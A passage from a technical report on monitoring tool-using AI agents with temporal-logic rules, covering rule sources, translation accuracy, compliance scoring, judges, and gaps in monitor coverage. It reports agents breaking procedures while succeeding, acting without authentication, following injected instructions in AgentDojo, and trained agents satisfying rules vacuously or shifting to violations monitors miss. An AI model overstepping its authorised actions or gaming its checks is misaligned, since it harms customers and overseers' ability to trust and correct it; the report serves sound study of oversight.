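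Rules can also become impossible to satisfy together before any one of them fails. In De Giacomo and colleagues' ticket-booking example, a customer who pays must eventually collect a ticket, and no booking can have both a ticket and a cancellation. If a customer pays and then cancels, they could still satisfy either rule by breaking the other, so neither is permanently violated on its own. An automaton built from all the rules together reports a permanent violation as soon as the customer cancels.

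De Giacomo and colleagues also write rules about the verdicts of other rules. For instance, if a booking has both a ticket and a cancellation, the customer must return the ticket. A shop could require the agent to alert a supervisor after an unapproved refund. The refund monitor can't express this requirement because it stays in *violated* whatever the agent does next.

### Assumptions and guarantees

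Sometimes an agent breaks a rule because something else failed first. Xiao and colleagues therefore write each rule as a *contract* with two formulas, an *assumption* about the environment and a *guarantee* about the agent. In their example, the assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data, and the guarantee is that the agent keeps refunds within the authorised limit. A run satisfies the contract if the assumption is false or the guarantee is true.

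During a run, each contract has one of three values. It is *idle* if its assumption is permanently violated, *fail* if its guarantee is permanently violated and its assumption is not, and *active* otherwise. An active contract may have an unmet obligation, such as a confirmation the agent hasn't sent. If the obligation is still unmet when the run ends and the assumption holds, the contract fails.

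Under these definitions, a service failure late in a run can keep an agent's earlier violation from counting when the finished run is scored. Suppose the contract assumes that the policy service always returns valid data. The agent pays an unapproved refund at step 4, and the service breaks down at step 9. The assumption is then false for the whole run, so the contract ends as idle and the refund does not count against the agent. An assumption that covered only the steps up to the refund would avoid this. A gate would also avoid it, because it would block the refund at step 4.

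ContrAgent also searches its library of contracts for conflicts before any agent runs. It checks whether any trace could satisfy all the assumptions and guarantees at once. If none could, it lists the smallest sets of contracts that cannot all be satisfied together. It ignores sets whose assumptions already exclude one another, because those contracts never apply at the same time. For numeric rules, it adds basic arithmetic facts, such as that a count of at most 5 cannot be above 7.

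This search finds contracts that no run can satisfy together. It would not flag the two ticket rules, since a run without a cancellation satisfies both. At run time, ContrAgent checks each contract separately, so it can report which one failed. However, it would also miss the ticket conflict until a run violated one of the rules.

### Counters and progression at run time

Xiao and colleagues keep counts outside the automaton, so a limit of 2,000 transfers needs no more states than a limit of two. But the count has to stay correct. For example, when the gate rejects a call, ContrAgent has to undo that call's effect on the count.

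ContrAgent also avoids building whole automata during enforcement. It stores the remaining formula and progresses it after each event, so it computes only the states that the run visits. The saving can be large. *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (2026) notes that the full DFA can be doubly exponential in the size of the formula. *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (2026) proves that the DFA of a progressed formula is never larger than the DFA of the original.

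The disadvantage is that progression can report a violation late. ContrAgent reports one only when the remaining formula simplifies to "false". Suppose the two ticket rules were one formula. After the payment and the cancellation, the remaining formula would require both F ticket and G ¬ticket. No run can satisfy both, but a program that only simplifies formulas may not detect this, and would then report the violation only when the run ends. A full automaton would report it immediately. *Live LTL Progress Tracking* (Brindise, Langbort and Ornik, 2026) accepts a similar limitation in its tracker, which leaves "p and not p" open as long as p is unknown.

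Brindise and colleagues avoid progression for another reason. A single remaining formula doesn't show how the agent satisfied the earlier parts, so their tracker gives every part its own status (true, false or open) at every step. The refund monitor also loses this history. Its *approved* state is the same whether the supervisor approved once or approved, withdrew and approved again. That is enough for deciding whether to pay, but somebody investigating a disputed refund would need the full trace.

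### Where the rules come from

The most direct source of rules is an expert who knows both the policy and the logic. Few people know both, but ready-made patterns help, such as those in DECLARE, a language for business processes. Its "response" pattern, G(a → F b), means that b must follow a, and its "precedence" pattern, ¬b W a, means that a must come before b. The expert only has to choose a pattern and fill in the propositions.

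Many policies already exist as documents, and a language model can translate them into formulas. In ContrAgent, the model first turns a sentence into a formula with placeholders, and ordinary code then replaces the placeholders with tests from the fixed vocabulary. The system translates each formula back into English so that a person can compare it with the original. Xiao and colleagues used libraries that people had inspected in this way, so their results don't show how well the translation would work without review.

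An older method is to ask the model for the procedure itself. In *Automaton-Based Representations of Task Knowledge from Generative Language Models* (2022), Yang, Gaglione and colleagues had GPT-3 list the steps of a task and used a parser to turn each step into a state. They then checked the automaton against separately written rules and used any counterexamples to revise the prompts. That check can catch a missing step only if a rule requires that step.

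A third source is a *gold trace*, a recorded run known to be correct. Elkoussy and Perez generate theirs with a program that carries out each benchmark task, then derive rules about which tools the agent must call, in what order, how often and with what arguments. These rules don't have to be translated from English. But one good trace doesn't show which of its features are required. In the good refund run, the agent looks up the order before requesting approval. A rule copied from that trace could forbid looking it up afterwards, although the shop has no such policy. The problem is smaller in a benchmark, where the designer decides that one procedure is correct.

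Researchers can also learn an automaton from ordinary runs. In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) recorded an agent trying to break into each of 12 deliberately vulnerable virtual machines 20 times. A language model sorted the commands and their outputs into categories. The learning algorithm Alergia then arranged the labelled runs in a tree and merged points from which the runs continued similarly. The result for each machine was a Markov chain, a set of states with probabilities for moving between them. One chain showed that when the agent discovered a permission that would give it full control, the agent used that permission immediately only 30% of the time.

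The learned chains helped a small model break in more often. It succeeded on 23 of 60 attempts when a program tracked its position in the chain and suggested one step at a time, compared with 1 of 60 without help. Giving it the most common successful path in advance led to only 7 successes.

However, these chains describe what an agent did, and a monitor needs rules for what the agent should do. If half the recorded refund agents had skipped authentication, the chain would include skipping it as a normal route to payment. A person could use the chain to find behaviour that needs a rule, or a monitor could flag runs that depart from the chain. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues leave run-time monitoring to future work.

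### How accurate translation is

A translation is correct if it accepts exactly the same traces as the intended formula. It doesn't need to use the same symbols. To measure this, English, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, built a benchmark called VLTL-Bench and tested the stages of translation separately. One stage translates the logic of a sentence whose propositions are already placeholders. Another, *grounding*, links each phrase to the right proposition, so that "drop off the long chair to the loading dock" becomes deliver(bench, loading_dock). The best results were:

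| Stage | Search and rescue | Traffic lights | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, with placeholders supplied | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Grounding every phrase in a sentence | 69% | 51% | 13% |
| Whole pipeline | 54% | 60% | 46% |

The last row looks too high, since a pipeline should not produce the right formula more often than it finds the right propositions. Its figures almost exactly match the same paper's figures for how often the formula accepted one good example trace and rejected one bad one. A wrong formula can pass that test, so the true accuracy in the warehouse was probably well below 46%.

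The perfect logic scores also call for some caution, because the benchmark has only 43 sentence templates. The grounding tests used GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, and current models would probably do better. Still, grounding is likely to remain the harder part for a shop whose policy requires "manager sign-off" when three different tools each record something like a sign-off.

*NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) shows that formulas often pass automatic checks but have the wrong meaning. Its translator produced a grammatical formula 93.7% of the time, and 86.2% of the time the formula was also possible to satisfy and not trivially true. But only 27.8% of outputs had the intended meaning, so at least 58% of outputs passed every automatic check and were still wrong. Older general models given five examples in the prompt did worse, with GPT-4o at 14.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 15.4%.

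*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) is more positive and finds that models translate accurately enough to be useful in practice with only a few examples in the prompt. However, the models often reversed an "if ... then". For refunds, that would turn "every refund is eventually confirmed" into G(confirm → F refund), which requires a new refund after every confirmation. Another requirement was that only the person who started a call could talk and the others could only listen, and the models often translated just one half. A careful reviewer should notice a reversed rule in the back-translation, but a missing half is harder to spot because the half that was translated is correct.

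Restricting the possible outputs can reduce translation errors. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) replaces text generation with multiple-choice questions, such as whether an instruction forbids a place and which place it means. On one benchmark, for a mining rover, this method made 3.6 times fewer errors than the best fine-tuned language model tested. Every output is grammatical, but the version with a fixed list of questions can't produce a rule that its designers didn't anticipate. A second version, for nested rules, chooses the formula's symbols level by level.

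Elkoussy and Perez avoid translation by writing rules directly in terms of tool names and arguments. For an organization with a few dozen rules, this may well be less work than checking a model's translations.

### Limits

Combining rules can multiply the number of states. The automata for the five refund formulas have 4, 3, 3, 3 and 2 states, so a combined automaton could have as many as 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 216. It needs only six, because the run can't reach most combinations and many of the others are equivalent. Larger sets of rules may not reduce as much, and ten unrelated three-state rules could require 59,049 states. *A Compositional Framework for On-the-Fly LTLf Synthesis* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes large conjunctions of small formulas as common in practice. The paper is about computing a strategy that satisfies the rules, which is harder than monitoring because a monitor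 only has to follow one run. A monitor can keep the automata separate or use progression, but it may then detect conflicts between rules late.

LTLf has no variables either, so the labelling function has to compare values. Some systems extend the logic instead. Elkoussy and Perez add quantifiers such as "for every file the agent read", and their checker makes one copy of the rule for each file in the trace. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) allows rules to compare arguments, results and database facts directly. One of its rules requires an identity check to have returned the order's owner before the agent opens the order. A logic solver checks each proposed call against the trace, which handles values nobody listed in advance, but the check can no longer use a small fixed table.

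An LTLf formula is true or false of one trace at a time, so checking each run separately can't show whether similar customers get the same decision. Suppose two customers with the same purchase history make the same request, and the agent refunds one and refuses the other. The monitor can report no violations in either run, because each one follows the rules. To check that the decisions are consistent, somebody would have to match up comparable runs and replay each pair together, with propositions that compare the two decisions.

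## Scoring finished runs

Scoring finished runs is the easiest use of a monitor. The scorer replays the trace through the transition table, without the agent, its model or its tools. Every tool result is already in the trace, and no agent is waiting for permission to act. Because the run is over, the scorer can also decide whether it satisfied rules such as "every refund is eventually confirmed", which a gate cannot decide during the run.

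This makes it easy to change a rule and rescore old runs. On τ²-bench, ContrAgent's median checking time was 0.59 milliseconds per call, so checking a million calls would take roughly ten minutes. The rules also apply to any agent that uses the same tools. Xiao and colleagues replayed one set of rules over recorded SOPBench runs from 23 models. For 19 of the models, the rules wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the safe runs, and the highest rate for any model was 4.5%.

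### What a replay adds to a check of the result

An agent can break a rule during a run without the violation showing in the final result. *BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an account that holds $60 and must never fall below $20. An agent breaks the rule by paying a $60 bill, but later refunds bring the balance back up, so a check of the closing balance misses the violation. In the benchmark, which adapts the procedures of a payments company, four runs by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell below the required reserve but ended above it and reached their goals.

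Zhao and colleagues count a run as a strict success only if the agent achieves the requested outcome, obeys the rules about how to get there, and leaves protected records alone. An approval for a payment counts only if it came before the payment and covered its actual terms. The checks accept any sequence of actions that meets these conditions, so the agent doesn't have to copy a reference solution. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) treats side effects similarly. It defines which changes the user authorised for each task and counts any other change as a violation, even if the task succeeds.

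Rules that depend on facts in a database are harder to check against a finished trace, because the trace may not contain those facts. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) fixes the facts when each test is generated. If an employee asks for a computer display and the test specifies that one is in stock, any run in which the agent orders a new one fails. This works for benchmarks, but a shop scoring real refunds would have to query its records or save a copy of them with each trace.

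### AgentLTL's compliance score

A single verdict of *violated* gives no idea of how much of the procedure the agent followed. Elkoussy and Perez therefore give each rule a weight and compute a compliance score:

C = 1 − (total weight of violated rules) / (total weight of all rules)

They sort the rules into six layers, so that a wrong turn, a wrong order and a wrong number count separately. The table shows their weights, with refund rules added as examples:

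| Layer | What it checks | Weight per rule | Refund rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Branching | The agent takes the required branch and avoids the forbidden one | 2 | Calls the refund tool, not the store-credit tool |
| 2. Given arguments | Arguments taken directly from the prompt | 1.5 | The refund names order 1182 |
| 3. Full sequence | The whole procedure, in order | 4 | Identity check, approval request, refund, confirmation |
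| 4. Pair order | The order of two particular calls | 3 each | Identity check before approval request; approval request before refund; refund before confirmation |
| 5. Call counts | How often the agent makes a call | 3 | Exactly one refund |
| 6. Exact arguments | All arguments, including computed values | 1 | The amount is $40 |

The weights of these eight rules add up to 20.5. Suppose an agent checks the customer's identity, pays the $40, asks for approval afterwards and receives it, and then sends the confirmation. It breaks the full-sequence rule (4) and the rule that the approval request comes before the refund (3). Its score is

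1 − 7/20.5 ≈ 0.66

One mistake has lowered its score twice because the two rules overlap. An agent that follows the procedure perfectly but refunds $4,000 instead of $40 breaks only the last rule and scores 0.95. Elkoussy and Perez have a good reason to give exact arguments a low weight, since one early arithmetic error in a long calculation makes every later argument wrong too. A shop would probably give them more weight.

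The bad run from the start of this report, in which a supervisor withdraws the approval before the payment, gets a perfect 1.0 because the eight rules don't mention withdrawals. Adding the withdrawal rule with a weight of 3 lowers the score only to 1 − 3/23.5 ≈ 0.87, although the shop has paid out $40 without a valid approval. The automaton from the first section ends this run in *violated*.

So the average helps show where agents go wrong, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether a run was acceptable. As one compromise, *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) caps the weighted average at the lowest score on any critical check. If the withdrawal rule were critical and scored either 0 or 1, the bad run would get 0. The average can also serve as a training reward, where partial credit matters more.

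### Compliance and correct answers in seven models

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on 12 kinds of procedure, such as adding numbers until the total passes a target. The tools do simple arithmetic and have names like "tool_a", so the agent can't guess the procedure from general knowledge. Each model made 360 runs without any enforcement. The sequence and pair-order columns give the share of checks passed:

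| Model | Full sequence | Pair order | Compliance score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

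Every model scored lowest on the full-sequence layer. Every model except DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed at least 83% of the checks in each of the four layers that don't concern order. The models mostly chose the right tools and arguments but called the tools in the wrong order.

Compliance and correctness often diverged. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 94% of the tasks correctly but followed the full sequence in 15% of the checks. Qwen3-Next-80B had the second-best compliance score but got fewer than half of the answers right. In one kind of task, Gemma-4-26B scored 96.5% on compliance and 6.7% on correctness. Across all 84 combinations of model and procedure, the correlation between the two measures was 0.60.

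The ordering failures may be less serious than they look. The benchmark's tools keep no state between calls, so two calls that don't use each other's results return the same numbers in either order. Elkoussy and Perez suggest that models often batched calls that the procedure listed one after another, which would save time and do no harm here. For refunds, the order determines whether a valid approval existed when the money was sent. The scores show that these models often depart from a prescribed order, but not how often they would do so when the order affects the outcome.

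### Successes that break a rule

τ²-bench comes closer to real work, with agents that handle customers of a shop, an airline and a phone company under a written policy. Its standard score depends on the outcome. Xiao and colleagues replayed 4,464 traces from four models that date from 2025 and added a stricter measure, which requires the agent to succeed on all four attempts at a task without breaking any of the 37 policy rules they could check. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of tasks with four successful outcomes, and the second is the percentage with four successes and no violations:

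| Model | Retail | Airline | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 59.6 / 0 | 36.0 / 0 | 25.4 / 0 |
| Claude 3.7, one rule excluded | 59.6 / 59 | 36.0 / 26 | 25.4 / 19 |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.6 / 46.5 | 40.0 / 28.0 | 19.3 / 12.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 38.6 / 13.2 | 26.0 / 14.0 | 17.5 / 2.6 |
| o4-mini | 45.6 / 41.2 | 38.0 / 30.0 | 26.3 / 12.3 |

One formatting rule causes most of the zeros for Claude 3.7. All three policies forbid the agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same turn, and Claude did both in 97–99% of its successful traces. Without that rule, Claude moves from last place to first in retail, since no other model succeeded four times on more than 52.6% of the tasks.

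The rule has some value because it catches an agent that writes "your refund is on its way" in the same turn as the refund call, before the result shows whether the call worked. But the monitor counts a harmless message like "one moment, please" as the same violation. The remaining violations deserve more attention. In telecom, for example, 46% of o4-mini's successful traces broke rules about looking up the customer's data usage before taking action.

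Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern with a different method. Their tool, AgentPex, uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and judge each trace against them. Of 58 traces in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned full marks on τ²-bench, 48 (83%) contained a violation. Of the 723 recorded violations, 449 were of the rule against sending text and a tool call at the same time. In another violation, the agent added $248 and $259 without the required calculator tool, though its answer of $507 was correct. o4-mini had the best average score on workflow rules, but it was the only one of the three models to change customers' accounts without authenticating the customers, which it did seven times. Sharma and colleagues warn that developers will stop reading the alerts if trivial and serious violations are reported together.

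Someone has to decide which rules matter. In an example from *AgentTrustCI* (2026), an agent searches a product catalogue before fetching an item, although the rules permit only the direct fetch. The customer gets the correct description with or without the extra search, and the workflow's owner decides whether that search is a fault.

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) defines a *corrupt success* as a correct result that an agent reached by breaking the procedure. The study tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, with GPT-5 as the judge. Between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt, depending on the model and domain. Excluding corrupt successes lowered Mistral's success rate in retail from 68% to 16% and Kimi's from 61% to 27%, which put Mistral below Kimi.

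These figures include errors that a tool-call monitor could not detect. Cao and colleagues also disqualified runs in which the agent misstated the policy, invented a price or ignored a customer's question. Forbidden actions made up only 24–35% of the errors among the corrupt successes in the airline domain, and a tool-call monitor would have missed most of the rest.

Newer models still fail this kind of test. On BizAgentBench, Claude Opus 5 achieved strict success in 64.0% of runs and GPT-6 Sol in 61.3%. The remaining runs include failures of both outcome and procedure. The two can be separated for a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B. It reached the goal in 42.0% of runs and achieved strict success in 32.7%, so about 22% of the runs that reached the goal broke another requirement. That is well below 83%, but the two benchmarks have different rules, and BizAgentBench concentrates on requirements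 with business consequences.

*PolicyGuide* (2026) tests a system that guides an agent through the whole workflow. Two of its authors independently wrote rules for telecom tasks, such as diagnosing a fault before trying to fix it, and then agreed on the required order. With guidance, 56.2% of 160 runs had the right outcome and followed every applicable rule, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary agent.

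### Whether an answer has support in the trace

A replay can also check the agent's final answer against what it read. Elkoussy and Perez asked three models where functions and classes were defined in 16 Python repositories. Their rule required every file path, function and identifier in the answer to match something in a file that the agent had opened. They collected 1,917 traces, half with an ordinary prompt and half with a strict one that told the agent to refuse if it couldn't find the evidence.

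Correct answers that also satisfied the rule never exceeded 4.1% for any model and prompt. With the ordinary prompt, Qwen3.5-397B answered about half of the questions correctly and never satisfied the rule. Elkoussy and Perez take this as a sign that models answer from memory. However, their detailed results show 52% correct answers on obscure repositories and 24% on famous ones, the opposite of what we would expect if models answered from memory, and their discussion reverses the trend. Famous repositories may be larger and harder to search.

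The strict prompt raised the share of answers that satisfied the rule, but mostly through refusals. "I don't know" contains no names to check, so it passes automatically. Refusals made up 92% of the passing answers from Qwen3.5-397B under this prompt, and 71% of those from Gemma-4-31B. The rule also accepts some wrong answers, such as when an agent opens the wrong file and names it as the answer.

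Elkoussy and Perez then asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro to judge whether each trace supported its answer. The judge and the rule agreed on 77.6% of the traces, which sounds high. But the rule accepted 20.9% of the answers and the judge 6.4%. If both had accepted answers at random at those rates, they would have agreed on

0.209 × 0.064 + 0.791 × 0.936 ≈ 75.4%

of them. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

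κ = (0.776 − 0.754) / (1 − 0.754) ≈ 0.09

The numbers imply that the rule and the judge agreed on accepting only about 2.5% of the answers, so the rule rejected roughly six in ten of the answers that the judge accepted. This does not fit Elkoussy and Perez's conclusion that the judge treated the rule as necessary but not sufficient. The two methods may disagree partly because the rule ignores directory listings, while the judge could treat a path in a listing as evidence. They agree too little for either to replace the other, and only people checking a sample by hand could establish which was right more often.

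### Monitors and language-model judges

Cost matters less for finished runs than for gating. For each trace, AgentPex used about nine model calls, 77,621 tokens and 139 seconds, and cost $0.019. Judging 10,000 traces would cost about $190, and many could be judged in parallel. A monitor costs almost nothing to run, but somebody has to write and maintain its rules, which could easily cost more than the judge.

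Repeatability is a stronger reason to use a monitor. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, then repeated the identical test. The total score moved by about one point, but the result changed on 21.2% of the prompts, even at temperature zero, the setting that should minimise randomness. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports 86% consistency when the same judge repeats a comparison at a higher temperature, and 76% agreement between different judges. Such changes largely cancel out when a developer ranks models over thousands of runs, but they are a serious problem when a shop has to decide whether one refund broke the rules. However, judges may be more consistent on procedural questions, because checking whether an approval came before a payment is a less vague task than choosing the better of two answers.

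Judges also make mistakes that an exact test avoids. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists several that are specific to agent traces, including favoring longer runs and missing wrong arguments or calls to tools that don't exist. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) finds that judges too readily accept an agent's confident claim of success. A monitor that checks only tool calls and results is unaffected by such claims.

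Human reviewers confirmed most of the violations that the judges reported. Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 airline runs that their judge had marked as corrupt successes and confirmed 94–95% of them. Sharma and colleagues checked 13 violations reported by AgentPex and found no false alarms. Both reviews looked mainly at runs that the judge had flagged, so they give little indication of how many violations it missed.

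Judges have the advantage when a violation depends on meaning. On R-Judge, ContrAgent had an F1 of 91.8%, with 97.0% precision and 87.0% recall. It therefore missed about 39 of the 301 unsafe records and wrongly flagged about eight safe ones. The human baseline was about 89%. Tool calls alone couldn't reveal the danger in the missed records, much as an agent uses the same tool in the same way to send an abusive email or a polite one. The result may overstate how well the monitor works, because Xiao and colleagues based its rules on R-Judge's own list of risks.

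Sharma and colleagues suggest checking each rule with the method that suits it. For the refund, exact tests can check the order of events, the amount and the account. A judge can then decide whether the confirmation message describes the payment accurately, which the five original propositions don't cover.

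## Testing what the monitor fails to check

A clean verdict means that the run broke none of the written rules, as far as the labelling function could tell. The shop wants to know whether the agent did anything it shouldn't have, but written rules almost never cover every such action. Software engineers call this problem *specification incompleteness*.

### Four kinds of gap

The simplest gap is a missing rule. Suppose the monitor had only four of the five refund formulas and lacked the one about withdrawals. The bad run, in which a supervisor withdraws the approval before the payment, satisfies the other four, so the monitor would accept it. Adding the missing formula would fix the problem, since the proposition *withdraw approval* already exists.

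No formula can check a condition if the proposition it needs is missing. Kamath and colleagues describe a shop whose policy requires refunds to go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card insisted on a refund to PayPal, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to comply even though its instructions contained the policy. None of the refund monitor's five propositions concerns the destination, so such a run would end in *done*. The trace may not record how the customer paid, so Kamath and colleagues' system looks it up. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) replays recorded runs against temporal rules and concludes that the contents of the trace matter as much as the power of the rule language.

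A run can also satisfy a rule only because the situation the rule covers never arose. This is called *vacuous satisfaction*. The good refund run contains no withdrawal, so it satisfies the withdrawal rule regardless of what the agent would have done after one. This is harmless in a single run, but if ten thousand runs in a row pass this way, the shop still doesn't know whether its agent respects withdrawals or whether the labelling function can detect them. For example, supervisors might be withdrawing approvals by email while the labelling function reads only the case record.

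Some rules are wrong. Suppose the shop wants the agent to authenticate the customer before anything else, and somebody writes a rule against every tool call before *authenticate*. The identity check is itself a tool call, so a gate would block it and the agent could never start. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, had a language model turn written policies into rules, and the model produced this same deadlock. It also wrote a rule backwards. A phone company's policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue.

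People usually notice when a rule is too strict because work stops, but they see no sign of trouble when a rule is too loose. In *Sapien* (2026), one policy restricted a parameter under the wrong name, which left the real parameter unrestricted. A $42 refund limit would fail the same way if it read "amount" when the tool's field was called "total", and treated a missing field as zero.

### How much a monitor misses

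A monitor's *recall* is the share of violating runs it flags. Its *coverage* is the share of violations its rules can express and catch, so recall equals coverage when the labels are perfect. The SOPBench replay by Xiao and colleagues comes close to measuring coverage. They attribute most missed violations to missing rules, because correcting the most influential proposition (whether the agent's main action succeeded) raised recall only from 75.1% to 75.4%.

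The result supports a narrower conclusion. The experiment corrected only one proposition, so errors in others could explain some of the misses. The test also cannot distinguish a missing rule from a missing proposition, because neither produces a wrong label. For every model, wrong values and exceeded limits made up at least 74% of the violations caught, so the experiment gives less information about rules about order.

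Recall across the 23 models ranged from 54.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 100% for GPT-5 and o1, but the two perfect scores are based on only 14 and 3 unsafe runs. Among models with at least 100 unsafe runs, recall ranged from 63.7% to 81.0%. The figure for Gemini 2.5 Flash is surprisingly low, given that using the same rules as a gate in live runs of that model raised the share of forbidden tasks handled safely from 32% to 98%. Both figures depend on the runs being checked as well as on the rules, and the live tasks and recorded runs may differ in their mix of violations.

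Two of the three authors belong to Sponsio Labs, which develops an open-source monitor of this kind, and ContrAgent grew out of it. The company has some reason to attribute missed violations to missing rules, since its users can add more rules. But missing a quarter of violations is an unflattering result to publish.

To see what 75% recall means in practice, suppose that 10% of runs contain a violation and that the monitor raises no false alarms. Out of 1,000 runs, 100 contain a violation and the monitor flags 75 of them. It clears the other 925, of which 25 contain a violation, or 2.7%. For a violation rate p and recall r, the share of cleared runs with a violation is

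p(1 − r) / (1 − pr)

With recall of 54.7%, 4.8% of the runs that the monitor passes would contain a violation. The shop can't work this out from the monitor's reports alone, because they show violations in only 7.5% of runs, when the true rate is 10%.

### Why recall changes with the agent

Recall is an average over kinds of violation, weighted by how often each occurs. Suppose the 100 violating runs consist of 75 refunds without approval, which the monitor catches, and 25 refunds to the wrong card, which it can't detect. Someone then trains the agent with the monitor's verdict as its reward, and the agent learns to always get approval. If it makes no new mistakes, the 25 wrong-card refunds remain and recall falls from 75% to zero. If the other 75 runs also become wrong-card refunds, 10% of all runs still contain a violation. The monitor detects no violations in either case, so the 2.7% figure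 no longer applies.

This matters for systems such as Elkoussy and Perez's, which uses the same rules to score runs and train agents. A developer could keep some checks out of the reward and use them only for evaluation, but training may still affect behaviour those checks don't cover.

Recall can vary widely between models, even without training. Zhang (2026), in *Why Formal Monitors Fail*, derived eight temporal rules from attacks on GPT-4o-mini in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in tool results. The rules caught 75% of attacks on DeepSeek-chat and 6% of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Zhang attributes the difference to the variety of successful attacks, which nearly all follow one pattern on some models but many patterns on others. If each rule catches exactly one pattern, n rules can catch at most the attacks that follow the n most common patterns. New rules derived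 from attacks on Gemini did no better.

The assumption that each rule catches only one pattern is too strong in general. A rule that allows payments only to accounts the customer has named could stop many different attacks, and Yu and colleagues needed only three rules for nine kinds of attack on a banking agent. Zhang's figures for the limit are also inconsistent. Zhang says that eight rules could catch at most 27% of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the seven largest patterns listed in the paper make up 40% of the missed attacks used to calculate that limit. The measured differences in recall are better evidence than the formula.

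### Seeded violations and mutated rules

A *seeded violation* is a run written or altered to break the policy. For each sentence of the policy, a tester can write one run that breaks it and a similar run that doesn't. For refunds, one pair could be a payment to the wrong card and a payment to the right one, and another could be a second refund and a retry after a failed refund. The tester should work from the policy without seeing the rules, because somebody who overlooked a clause when writing the rules will probably overlook it again in the tests.

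Xiao and colleagues ran a small test of this kind. They wrote four rules about order, history and counts, and for each rule they made a run that broke it even though every call was legitimate on its own. Their monitor caught all four violations and accepted the compliant versions. The test confirms that the automata work, but it can't reveal a missing rule, because the researchers designed each violation to break a rule they already had.

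*Mutation testing* checks whether the tests would catch a mistake in the rules. A program makes one small change to the rules, producing a *mutant*, and runs the tests again. If every result stays the same, the mutant survives, which means the tests miss that mistake. The refund table has 30 cells, and each could contain any of five wrong states, so there are 150 mutants. The good run and the bad run together use only seven cells, so at least 115 mutants would survive both. One of them allows a second refund after the case is finished. No agent has to run, so a program can replay a whole library of traces through all 150 tables almost instantly.

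In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) applied the method to ten systems in which several agents share tools and hand work to one another. They made 1,084 mutants and ran the agents on both the original and the changed versions. The best of three ordinary test suites detected 71.7% of the mutants when they looked for changes in tool use or handovers, but only 55.9% when they looked for forbidden calls. Deleted restrictions were the hardest to detect, at 19–28%. Those deletions did no immediate harm because the agent still couldn't reach the tool, but ordinary tests mostly check that an agent can do its job and rarely try what it must not do. A suite that tried every permitted and forbidden connection detected all the mutants.

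Some wrong rules are easier to find. Yu and colleagues used ordinary code to compare each generated rule with the list of tools, checking, for instance, that a tool takes the argument the rule reads. They found structural defects in 37% of the candidate rules for an airline and 13% of those for a shop. They also replayed rules over successful recorded runs to see which legitimate calls each would refuse. The backwards billing rule refused 47 of 49 payment requests. Replay finds rules that are too strict but misses rules that are too loose, because those refuse none of the recorded calls.

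Trying to prove that the rules meet a requirement can reveal loose rules, if somebody states the right requirement. In *Tether* (2026), the user states a broad requirement, such as that secret data must never reach the agent. A language model then tries to write a proof that the rules guarantee this for runs of any length, and the proof checker Lean checks the proof. The list of requirements can still be incomplete.

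### Checking for vacuous passes

Hardware engineers encountered this problem in the 1990s. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) quotes an IBM finding from 1997 that about 20% of specifications typically passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new design, and that these passes always indicated a real problem.

Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, gives a test for trained agents. It replaces the required response in a rule with "false" and evaluates the same trace again. For example, "every refund is eventually confirmed", G(refund → F confirm), becomes "no refund ever occurs", G ¬refund. A run with a confirmed refund satisfies the original rule but fails the stricter one, so it passed because of the confirmation. A run without any refund satisfies both, so it passed vacuously. The rule's score is the share of satisfying runs that pass vacuously.

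Bacchiani trained agents on a grid where they had to reach a goal and avoid holes. If they stepped on a certain square, they also had to visit a reset square later. One route to the goal used both squares and another, equally short, used neither. In 44 of 50 training runs, agents rewarded only for satisfying the whole formula satisfied the reset rule vacuously, by never stepping on the square that triggered it, more often than comparable agents did. In a taxi game, every trained agent avoided the maintenance warning, so the experiment didn't test whether any of them would make the required maintenance visit.

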